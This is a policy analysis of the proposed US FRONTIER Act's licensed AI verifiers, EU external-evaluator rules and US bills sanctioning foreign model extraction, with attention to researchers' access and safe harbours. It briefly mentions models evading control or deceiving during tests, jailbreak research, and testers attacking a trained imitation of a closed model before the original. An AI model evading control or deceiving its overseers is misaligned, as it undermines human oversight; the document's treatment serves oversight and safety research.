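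The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four cosponsors on 23 July. *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees that day and that it was still pending in early September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

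### Checking promises and judging risk

The bill applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

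Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage these risks, and pay a third party to check each year that they follow it. Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a government licence, to judge whether the framework and their other precautions are good enough.

| | Yearly compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
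| Revenue over the past 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Who may do the work? | Any competent third party | Only a licensed IVO |
| How often? | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| When does the duty begin? | One year after the bill becomes law | One year after the first IVO with room for a client gets its licence |
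| Rules on payment | Payment cannot depend on the result | None in the bill itself |
| Rules on financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The government must write rules on conflicts of interest |

Companies that later cross a threshold get at least 90 days to comply. The financial thresholds include the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates.

The two examinations could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Suppose a company promises in its framework to ask each new model ten questions about biological weapons. If it asks all ten, the compliance auditor should report that it kept its promise, but an IVO should report that ten questions are far too few.

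The IVO's job is also much more subjective. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO might therefore have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a disaster that has never happened. Two honest IVOs could disagree completely, so it matters who chooses between them.

### Who can get a licence

The Secretary of Commerce would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security to license and supervise IVOs. Section 3(c) gives this official 180 days to write the detailed rules. It requires applicants to submit a plan that covers:

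- the tests, measures and methods they would use, and how they would keep them up to date
- how they would recommend corrections and check that the developer made them
- any subcontractors they would use
- the technical qualifications of their staff and subcontractors

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry" and that every part of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on these decisions. IVOs would have to report their sources of funding and revenue, and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders.

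The bill combines a status test with a review of methods. This is more demanding than the declaration of independence that the EU accepts from vetted researchers, but it leaves most of the difficult definitions to the Under Secretary. For instance, the bill does not specify how long a former OpenAI employee must wait before assessing OpenAI, or whether a university that accepts free computing from Google is independent of the industry.

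The licensing test has no nationality requirement. The bill defines an IVO as an organisation operating in "interstate or foreign commerce" and requires "each person or entity" that wants to act as one to apply for a licence. A British or Indian organisation could therefore apply. In theory an individual could too, but they would struggle to show that they could monitor a company with thousands of staff. The Under Secretary may also add any rules reasonably necessary to run the system, which could include a rule against foreign control.

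Smaller organisations have a better chance of taking part as subcontractors. An IVO may give part of an assessment to a specialist organisation, such as a laboratory that knows how to test whether a model can help build a virus. The subcontractor must meet the same requirements on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and the IVO remains responsible for the whole assessment. A specialist nonprofit could therefore take part without examining a company's entire safety programme, but it would need an IVO to hire it.

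The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence for reasons that include departing seriously from its plan, losing its independence or using obsolete methods. An IVO can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable precautions, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This exception gives IVOs a reason to report doubtful cases in writing.

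### What the examiners see and what everyone else sees

Very large developers must give an IVO timely access to the staff, systems and unredacted records it reasonably needs. They may impose security and confidentiality rules if these are reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If a restriction materially limits the assessment, the IVO must describe the limit in its report. Compliance auditors are also entitled to the material they need, but the developer may restrict their note-taking and copying or require them to read documents on its premises.

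An IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes to a finished report before the government sees it. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will correct, and the IVO has seven more days to give its opinion on whether those corrections are enough. If an IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can then suspend the model.

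The public sees only a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove information where reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, safety measures, public safety, national security or privacy, but the public version must describe and justify what is missing. Federal or participating state law officers can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they consider too broad, but the IVO and outside researchers cannot. Journalists also could not obtain the report through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts it.

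Some secrecy is necessary, since a full report might explain how to get a model to help with a cyberattack, but it also hinders science. A vetted researcher under the Digital Services Act must promise to publish results free of charge, while an IVO has no right under the bill to publish anything itself. If an IVO invented a better way to detect deception in a model, the developer's confidentiality rules might prevent other scientists from testing the method.

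### Protection for IVOs but not for other researchers

If a model assessed by a licensed IVO contributed to a catastrophe, the bill would let victims sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the rules would be protected as a matter of law. This immunity does not cover compliance auditors. It is unclear whether it covers subcontractors, although the bill makes them "stand in the place of" the IVO.

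A reasonable argument for this immunity is that, without it, a nonprofit with a $10 million budget could face claims for $1 billion, which probably no insurer would cover. Only very large firms could then afford to become IVOs. However, the immunity removes an important penalty for careless work. The bill sets fines for developers but none for IVOs, so the main deterrent for an IVO would be the risk of losing its licence.

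The bill's immunity covers losses from catastrophes, so a developer could still sue an IVO for an ordinary breach of confidentiality. Researchers without a licence get no immunity, and the bill doesn't stop developers from suing them or closing their accounts. It therefore doesn't provide the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

The bill would give independent researchers more information. They could read the redacted reports, and developers would have to publish facts about each new frontier model in a machine-readable format so that others can check the developers' claims. A developer could also give outside evaluators access to an unreleased model before publishing its report on the model, because the bill does not count access for evaluation as deployment.

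Anyone could also confidentially report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. But most research findings would not qualify. A jailbreak counts only if it leads to such an incident, and a model's deception doesn't count if it happens during a test designed to provoke it. The Under Secretary must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

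The bill could make it harder for researchers to gain access in future. It bars states from imposing new duties on developers related to outside evaluation of catastrophic risks, and the ban expressly covers duties to give access to a model, its weights or its training data for that purpose. It would probably stop California from giving university researchers a right to test frontier models for biological risks. A state law about research on bias would be less likely to conflict with the ban, since bias rarely causes what the bill defines as a catastrophe.

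### Illinois, Virginia and the June draft

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. This requirement begins in January 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

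The Illinois audit resembles the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, not the IVO assessment, but the two audits would cover somewhat different companies. A young developer that spent $2 billion on AI over three years but earned $60 million would need an audit under the federal bill but not under the Illinois law. If the federal bill passes, the Illinois audit may never take effect. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 315 among the state laws targeted by the bill's restriction on states.

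Virginia has also passed a law on IVOs, but it "imposes no requirements" and instead gives directions to state officials, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. DLA Piper explains that the draft's sections on frontier developers and IVOs would have expired after three years. The July bill has no expiry date. This matters to prospective IVOs because few organisations would hire and train 30 specialists for a market that might disappear after three years.

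The June draft also protected employees and independent contractors from retaliation for providing information about violations of AI laws. The sponsors left this protection out of the July bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new rules. Employees could use the public channel for safety incidents, but a company can break the rules without causing an incident.

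This omission could also weaken the IVOs. An IVO has a right to interview a developer's employees, but the employees may be afraid to speak freely, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI.

### Approved evaluators in the EU

The EU relies on approved evaluators but does not license them. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which may pose "systemic risks" such as helping people make biological weapons. Before releasing such a model, a developer that has signed the chapter must normally test it and have independent external evaluators test it too.

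Evaluators qualify if they have significant expertise in the risk, have experience testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they receive. They do not need a university post, nonprofit status or a licence. A commercial testing firm could therefore qualify for the EU's evaluations of AI models, even though it would normally not qualify as a vetted researcher.

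The developer applies the criteria. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with the AI Act but doesn't approve each evaluator in advance. A developer may proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early, through a method such as the Code's example of a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when it assesses the model's risks. A developer also doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process.

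The exception for a failed search is understandable, because a developer can't hire qualified experts if there are none. But it also gives developers a reason to read the criteria strictly. A company that wanted to avoid an outside test could publish a call for evaluators, reject every applicant on the grounds of weak information security, and release the model on schedule. The AI Office could question that decision later, but people would already be using the model.

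The Code's rules are more generous to researchers after a model's release. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Technical retaliation would presumably include closing an account, so the promise comes close to providing both of the safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

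Evaluators keep this protection only if they behave responsibly. For instance, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days. Anthropic's public bug bounty, by comparison, sets no limit on how long testers may have to wait before publishing.

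The promise has two gaps. It covers only evaluators whom the developer has accepted, so a critic whose application fails gets nothing from it. And although a developer must not punish evaluators for an embarrassing paper, if it left them out of the next round, it would be hard to prove that the paper was the reason.

### Who picks and pays the examiner

Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would choose its own licensed compliance auditor and IVO, and would presumably pay them. An examiner who wants to be hired again would then have a reason to avoid offending the developer.

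The risk that an independent verification organization (IVO) will soften its reports to keep clients is greatest when there are few clients. Suppose there are five very large developers, each paying its IVO $10 million a year. An IVO that works for two of them would lose half its income if one left after a harsh report. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can lose one much more easily.

The bill bars payments that depend on the result of a compliance audit, but a developer can still pay the full fee for a critical report and then hire another auditor the next year. The ban on financial interests can't cover the audit fee, because the bill allows it, but it's unclear whether the ban covers $3 million of consultancy work for the same developer. For IVOs, the Under Secretary would have to write the rules on both questions.

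*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between the industry and auditing, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The paper calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

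One such model would be a common fund. Developers could pay a fee to the Under Secretary, who would assign each of them an IVO for a fixed term, perhaps by lot. An IVO would then not lose business by writing a harsh report. The bill already has the Under Secretary collect fees from large developers to cover the cost of registering them. An assigned IVO might know little about a company's systems, but the Under Secretary could draw lots only among IVOs with the right expertise.

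According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments now rely on public information, and developers who give deeper access usually do so through private contracts. These developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. Even an examiner the developer picks and pays would be an improvement if it had a legal right to see the records and had to report to the government.

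### How many organisations could qualify

Applicants for an IVO licence need technical expertise in frontier models and independence from the AI industry. Many people with this expertise gained it at AI companies, and many of the organisations that test frontier models depend on those companies for access, credits or income. A commercial evaluation firm that earns all its income from developers might be the most competent applicant and the least independent. The Under Secretary could find nobody to license if they interpret the independence requirement strictly, or could make it meaningless by interpreting it leniently.

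If no IVO got a licence, very large developers would never have to retain an IVO, because that duty begins only a year after the first licence is issued. The yearly compliance audit would start anyway. The bill would also require the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's auditing office, to report every year on how many IVOs have licences, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out. The report would also evaluate how independent IVOs are from the industry and recommend improvements.

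Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation programme with several levels and separate endorsements for specialities. A small group could gain an endorsement for biological risks, for example, without showing that it could audit a company's computer security. That would be a better route for new organisations than a single licence for everything, especially if several specialists could share one audit as a consortium, which Brundage and colleagues also encourage.

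The paper describes four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. At the lowest, which the authors consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and the authors think the top two levels aren't yet feasible. For now, a clean report from a licensed IVO would be weaker evidence than it might seem. Outside researchers may still find problems that the company didn't mention to its auditors.

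The paper therefore supports protecting other researchers too. It recommends "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing, designed so that nobody escapes responsibility for harm altogether. These protections would apply only if auditors follow established best practices. That condition works for a firm with written procedures, but it is less clear what it would require of an unaffiliated researcher, who may be using new methods because the established ones missed something.

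The authors are well informed, but some work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI systems, and a larger market for audits could benefit their employers.

### The case for competing verifiers

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act argue that private verifiers would know more and adapt faster than a government department. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Congress might need years to replace an outdated test, whereas a licensed verifier could do it in a week. The Department of Commerce would set the licensing criteria and step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, welcomes the bill as a way to create a competitive marketplace of verifiers.

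Competing for clients might lead IVOs to develop better tests, and developers would not have to wait for one overworked official inspector. If one IVO missed a whole category of risk, another might catch it, whereas a government agency that did all the assessments could make the same mistake about every developer.

But competition encourages IVOs to give developers what they want, which might be an easy assessment. The argument therefore depends on whether a lenient IVO would lose more than it gained. The power to revoke licences helps only if somebody discovers the leniency. The bill allows, but doesn't require, the Under Secretary to order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, and the wording seems to permit using a different IVO for this. If a second IVO redid the assessment for one report in ten, chosen at random, an IVO that wrote two reports a year would have about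 a 65% chance of being checked at least once within five years.

Other customers could also reward strictness. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems for sensitive uses, and that they clarify how insurance covers AI risks. A hospital or insurer that stood to lose money would have reason to distrust an IVO known for easy assessments, which would give developers that wanted their business reason to choose a stricter IVO.

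All this requires a competent licensing office. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions, even though that office would have to write most of the rules. The fees the bill collects from developers would pay only for registering them. A small office with 180 days to write the rules might copy the industry's existing practices, or take so long to process applications that the first IVO would start work years late.

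The office would also need independence from politicians. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the expert panels could only advise. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's existing AI centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If something similar happened to the licensing office, an IVO might hesitate to criticise a developer the administration favoured, for fear of losing its licence.

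Brundage and colleagues would give this supervision to a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, but the nonprofit would enforce them and could revoke auditors' accreditation. Ministers would therefore be less directly involved in decisions about individual licences. The nonprofit would still need funding that neither the developers nor the White House could easily cut off.

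## US bills against model extraction and the position of foreign researchers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a foreign organisation could apply for a licence to examine American developers. Two other American bills from 2026, both about model extraction (training one model on another's answers), could expose foreign researchers to sanctions for experiments that Americans could run without that risk.

On 15 April, Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). On 5 August, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced S. 5252, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act.

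### A federal definition that depends on the developer's terms

The House bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The querying must also do at least one of these things:

- get around access controls, identity checks or limits on location
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
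- break terms that specifically prohibit using the model's answers to train or improve another model

A breach of terms is therefore enough by itself. The bill sets no minimum number of queries and doesn't require the new model to compete with the one queried. A student who opens an account in their own name, pays for access and trains a tiny model for a thesis could meet the definition. The BLADE Act's definition is almost identical.

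Officials may infer the purpose of the querying from its volume and pattern, its focus on particular capabilities, the use of coordinated accounts, and its timing relative to another model's development. These signs could help expose a company that denies copying, but they are much less useful for telling a scientist from a competitor. A scientist may also send queries in bulk, about one capability, shortly before training a new model, and would probably describe all this in a paper.

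Both bills exclude training that complies with the owner's terms, falls within a "permitted exception", or has the owner's express authorisation. Neither bill defines "permitted exception" or specifies who may permit one. The phrase could refer to exceptions in the owner's own terms, such as OpenAI's for tools like classifiers, or in other laws. The first reading seems more likely because the phrase sits between two references to the owner's permission. A research exemption in another statute would count only under the second reading, which no court has had a chance to consider.

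Both bills call training within the owner's terms "a legitimate research method", so the owner would largely decide who benefits from the exclusion. If one developer let universities train small models on its answers and another banned everyone from doing so, the same experiment would be acceptable on the first company's model and an attack on the second's. A developer could also authorise a friendly laboratory and refuse a critic, or change its terms between studies.

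Unclear terms would have more serious consequences under these bills. If OpenAI's ban on developing competing models doesn't cover a small academic model, a researcher who trained one may have complied with that term and fallen within the exclusion. Today, a researcher who misjudges whether the ban applies might lose an account, but under the bills a foreign researcher could also face sanctions.

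In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado supports the House bill but objects to this reliance on terms of service, because companies' terms differ, change often and prohibit conduct that poses little or no security risk. The objection is persuasive because, under the Justice Department's charging policy, a breach of terms is not enough for a computer-crime charge, yet these bills would make it enough for sanctions against foreigners.

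### Who counts as an entity of concern

The House bill is aimed at an "entity of concern", which must be a foreign person or organisation. It can qualify in any of three ways:

- It is located in a country of concern, or it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.
- It operates under the direction or control of an entity based in such a country.
- It conducts or attempts a model extraction attack on a US-owned closed model, outside authorised training.

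The countries of concern are Russia and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The government could add others from a list of countries under US arms embargoes. But the part about attempted extraction mentions no country, so it covers a researcher in Canada or Japan as well as one in China. That scope is much broader than the bill's stated purpose of stopping "foreign adversaries".

The government could penalise a person or organisation in China only if it found that they had carried out an attack or supplied accounts for getting around location limits. A professor in Shanghai who asked Claude about history would not be extracting its capabilities, although Anthropic's country limits already forbid that use. If the professor trained a model on the answers, getting around those limits would meet the definition of an attack, even if Anthropic's terms allowed the training.

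Sharing an account could also expose foreign researchers to penalties. The BLADE Act defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign person who knowingly gives a "person of concern" an account that the developer's location rules would deny them. A lecturer in Singapore who lent one password to a co-author in Shanghai could fit this definition, even though the name suggests a business with thousands of false accounts. Under the BLADE Act, the lecturer would face penalties only if they also counted as a person of concern, for instance by taking part in extraction. The House bill is looser and might allow penalties even if the lecturer only supplied the account and the co-author carried out the extraction.

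### The same experiment in Michigan and Toronto

Suppose two professors want to know whether a small model inherits a large model's tendency to flatter users. One is an American citizen in Michigan and the other a Canadian citizen in Toronto. Each opens an account in their own name, collects 50,000 answers on unrelated subjects, trains a small model on them and tests it for flattery. The answers would cost about $2,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's price. In this example, the developer's terms ban training any other model on the large model's answers, and neither professor has permission.

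| Under the House bill | Michigan | Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Does the experiment fit the definition of an attack? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the exclusion apply? | No | No |
| Is the professor an entity of concern? | No, because they are not foreign | Yes, because they attempted extraction |
| Can the government put them on its public list of attackers? | No | Yes |
| Can it restrict exports to them? | No | Yes |
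| Can it freeze their American assets? | No | Yes |
| Can the developer close their account? | Yes | Yes |

The professor in Toronto would face these consequences only if the government identified them as an attacker. The Secretary of State would have 180 days to complete a first assessment, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to keep looking for later attacks. Anyone identified as having carried out an attack in the past year would go on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", which could stay online for up to five years. Being listed could damage an academic career even without any other penalty.

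A committee of government agencies would vote on whether to add attackers found after the first assessment to the Entity List. Foreign parties on this Commerce Department list cannot receive certain American goods, software and technology without an export licence. The committee could also list an attacker's affiliates. If it held the university responsible for the professor's experiment, a chemistry department that knew nothing about it might need a licence to import American equipment.

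The President could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main American sanctions law, to block the professor's property and transactions in the United States. Americans who dealt with the professor could then face penalties, so a conference in Boston might be unable to pay for the professor's flight. The bill has exceptions for humanitarian aid and for intelligence, law enforcement and national security work, but none for research.

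The US government is very unlikely to pursue a $2,000 experiment in Toronto, and the House bill would let officials decline to impose the two heaviest penalties. But a university lawyer would still have to warn the professor that the experiment fits the definition, and many researchers would probably choose another project. A developer could also mention the attackers list when asking a foreign critic to stop.

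Developers would also supply much of the evidence. Both bills create a confidential channel for reporting attacks, and the government could not publish developers' confidential information without their permission. Maldonado fears that opaque evidence could harm wrongly identified organisations, and wants a public summary of the evidence for each listing. Neither bill gives the accused a hearing before the government lists them, although existing rules let those on the Entity List ask for removal.

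### What the BLADE Act changes

The Senate bill is clearer than the House bill about who counts as American, but much harsher on anyone the government identifies.

| | House bill | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses attacks? | Secretary of State at first, then Secretary of Commerce, with other agencies | Secretary of Commerce, with other agencies |
| Is "United States person" defined? | No | Yes |
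| Entity List | A committee votes | Commerce must add every organisation identified |
| Sanctions | The President may impose them | The President must impose them |
| Waiver | None | The President may waive either penalty in the national interest |
| Safe harbour for research | None | None |

Under the BLADE Act, a "United States person" is a citizen, a permanent resident, an organisation formed under American law, or anyone located in the United States. The Canadian professor could therefore avoid the risk by running the experiment during a sabbatical in Michigan. An American citizen employed in Toronto would also be safe, but their university would still be a foreign organisation.

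The same definition protects a Chinese doctoral student in Michigan, at least while they stay there. If the student moved back to Shanghai after the experiment, they would become a foreign person located in a country of concern, and the bill doesn't clearly rule out listing them for work they did in America. The House bill doesn't define "United States person", so under that bill the student's position would be uncertain even before the move.

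*Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), from Senator Bill Hagerty's office, describes the bill as authorising export controls and sanctions, but the bill's text makes both mandatory. Officials could still decide not to identify the professor in Toronto as an attacker. If they did identify the professor as one, they could not issue a warning instead of the penalties, which only the President could waive, after sending Congress a written certification and a report.

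The two bills also differ on whose terms count. The House bill covers terms set by the owner or an "authorized provider", which would presumably include a cloud company that sells access to the model. The equivalent clause in the BLADE Act mentions only the owner. Under the House bill, a researcher who used Claude through Amazon would have to check both Anthropic's and Amazon's rules.

### Neither bill has passed

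The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8283 on 22 April, a week after its introduction, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS is a Washington think tank that favours strong action against extraction by China.

In June, Huizenga tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) kept the same definition of an attack but gave the Secretary of State's role to the Secretary of Commerce. The attempt almost certainly failed. The House considered the defence bill under a structured rule, which limits members to amendments the Rules Committee has selected. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of those amendments, omits Huizenga's proposal (No. 43). The only Huizenga amendment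 it includes is about sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain. The House had passed the defence bill by 23 July, the date of the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026).

The House did adopt an amendment that would keep certain foreign nationals from countries of concern out of the non-public areas of American national laboratories, with exemptions for permanent residents and authorised laboratory staff. That rule depends on citizenship, whereas the extraction bills define a country's researchers by where they are. A Chinese citizen working in Berlin could be barred from those areas, but citizenship alone would not make them an entity of concern under the extraction bills.

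The U.S. Senate referred the BLADE Act to its banking committee the day it was introduced. One of the sponsors, Tim Scott, chairs that committee, which should improve the bill's chances of a vote. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the House bill. Like the FRONTIER Act, both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first, alone or as part of another bill.

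### Proposed safe harbours

Maldonado recommends adding statutory safe harbours to the House bill for open-source development, academic research and "legitimate security testing". The article doesn't define these terms or mention nationality. The bill penalises only foreigners, so a safe harbour limited to researchers at American universities would protect hardly anyone who needed it.

A safe harbour for "academic research" could depend on the researcher's status or the purpose of the research. If it covered only university employees, it would protect a professor in Toronto but not an unaffiliated researcher in the same city. If it covered any research meant for publication, it would protect both, but a company could claim the same protection by publishing a paper about a model it had copied. A sensible compromise would be to cover researchers without a university post if they promised to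 follow conditions on how the results are used, such as not selling the trained model.

The safe harbour for security testing would help only testers who train another model. Neither bill affects ordinary testing, such as trying jailbreaks, because it doesn't involve such training. Some testers train a small imitation of a closed model, search the imitation for weaknesses with tools that need access to model weights, and then try the same attacks on the original. They would need protection for the training step, but even with a safe harbour in either bill, the developer could still close their accounts.

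Maldonado proposes redefining the prohibited conduct as intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. This could do more for researchers than a safe harbour would, because someone with an account in their own name would be safe without having to prove that their work was academic. It would not protect a researcher who lost an account halfway through a study and opened another under a colleague's name.

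CNAS uses a different definition of adversarial distillation, which would also solve the professor's problem. It covers large-scale, unauthorised extraction to develop models for a foreign adversary, or for entities under an adversary's jurisdiction or direction. A small model trained in Toronto for a paper on flattery would be outside the definition because of both its scale and its purpose. A large project at a Chinese university could still be covered, but researchers in friendly countries would no longer need an exemption.

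### The security case for excluding some countries

Supporters of the bills see extraction as a way for Chinese companies to make up for the advanced chips they cannot buy. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) argues that the House bill would close this loophole in American export controls. CNAS explains that a company can use a stronger model to write training data, reveal its reasoning, remove errors from existing data and grade a weaker model's answers. The stronger model's developer supplies the computing power for these tasks.

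The researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to refine its R1 model. CNAS also reports that MiniMax, one of the three companies, switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

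The US government has made similar accusations. In July, a senior White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly using Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" extraction (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

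The size of the benefit from extraction is harder to establish. CNAS acknowledges that measuring it directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the extracted data and once without. Nobody outside the companies has the necessary models and data, and the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS infers the benefit partly from the effort the companies have put into extraction. This effort is reasonable evidence that they find extraction useful, but it does not show how far behind they would be without it.

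These concerns give drafters a reason to treat a university in China differently from one in Canada. Even an honest professor in Shanghai may be unable to refuse if the state demands the data or the trained model, and American courts would struggle to enforce a promise to delete them. Sanctions are one of the few penalties that can affect that professor, whereas a developer could sue a professor in Toronto for breach of contract and realistically hope to collect damages.

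An academic experiment can also help Chinese companies by accident. If the professor in Toronto published all 50,000 answers, anyone could download and train on them. At 1,000 tokens per answer, the set would total 50 million tokens, less than 1% of the estimate for R1's example answers. But counting queries would be a poor way to separate small studies from serious copying. CNAS reports that Google detected a campaign of about 100,000 prompts, only twice the professor's number. That campaign may have yielded more than a billion tokens because it extracted long chains of reasoning. Restricting the release of raw answers would address the leak more directly than restricting access based on where researchers live.

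### Why safety research needs foreigners

One argument for including foreign researchers is that American developers sell their models around the world. A laboratory in India may notice that a safeguard works in English but fails in Tamil, which a team in California might never test. Foreign researchers also tend to depend less on American developers for jobs and on the American government for grants, so they may find it easier to publish a result that embarrasses either. The EU's vetted-researcher rules exclude no country by name.

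Some of the research these bills would discourage could help the United States protect itself. Maldonado warns that an extracted model may keep the original's capabilities but lose its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies already use Chinese models widely, and that those models can behave differently in ways ordinary tests may miss. On a closely related question, the experiment in Michigan and Toronto would test which behaviours survive when one model learns from another. CNAS calls for more controlled experiments on how much a model gains from distillation, but a foreign academic who ran one on a closed American model, against its terms, would meet the bills' definition of an attacker.

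Excluding honest researchers would also do little to stop the companies that Congress is worried about. According to CNAS, one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A company willing to do that does not need a research exemption, so denying one would mostly affect people who try to follow the rules. The strongest counterargument is that such companies could exploit an exemption open to Chinese universities. A company could ask a university to collect the model's answers and then claim that the developer had no right to cut off access.

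These arguments support different treatment for different kinds of research. A professor in China who only wants to measure how often a model gives dangerous advice needs answers to a limited set of questions, and a host university abroad could run the test and send back the scores. Training a model on many answers carries the risk that CNAS describes, and sending only scores would reduce that risk. Restricting the professor's access this way would allow some useful work that a ban based on location would stop.

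### Export controls can override an exemption

Even a broad research exemption may not help researchers if the government has forbidden the developer to serve them, because an exemption usually removes a restriction on the researcher, while an export control restricts the supplier. If the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to provide a model to people in India, Anthropic's promise to keep researchers' accounts open would not help researchers there. Nor would a statute protecting the research, unless Congress had written it to override export law.

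According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July, 19 days later. A research team that had planned a month of tests on either model would have lost most of that time, regardless of its qualifications or conduct.

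DIGIT described the controls as a restriction on foreign access to Mythos 5, which leaves it unclear whether they covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as people abroad. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" rule suits blueprints and source code better than a chatbot, whose users see only its answers. If the June order covered foreign nationals everywhere, a Canadian postdoctoral researcher in Michigan would have faced the same restriction as a colleague in Toronto.

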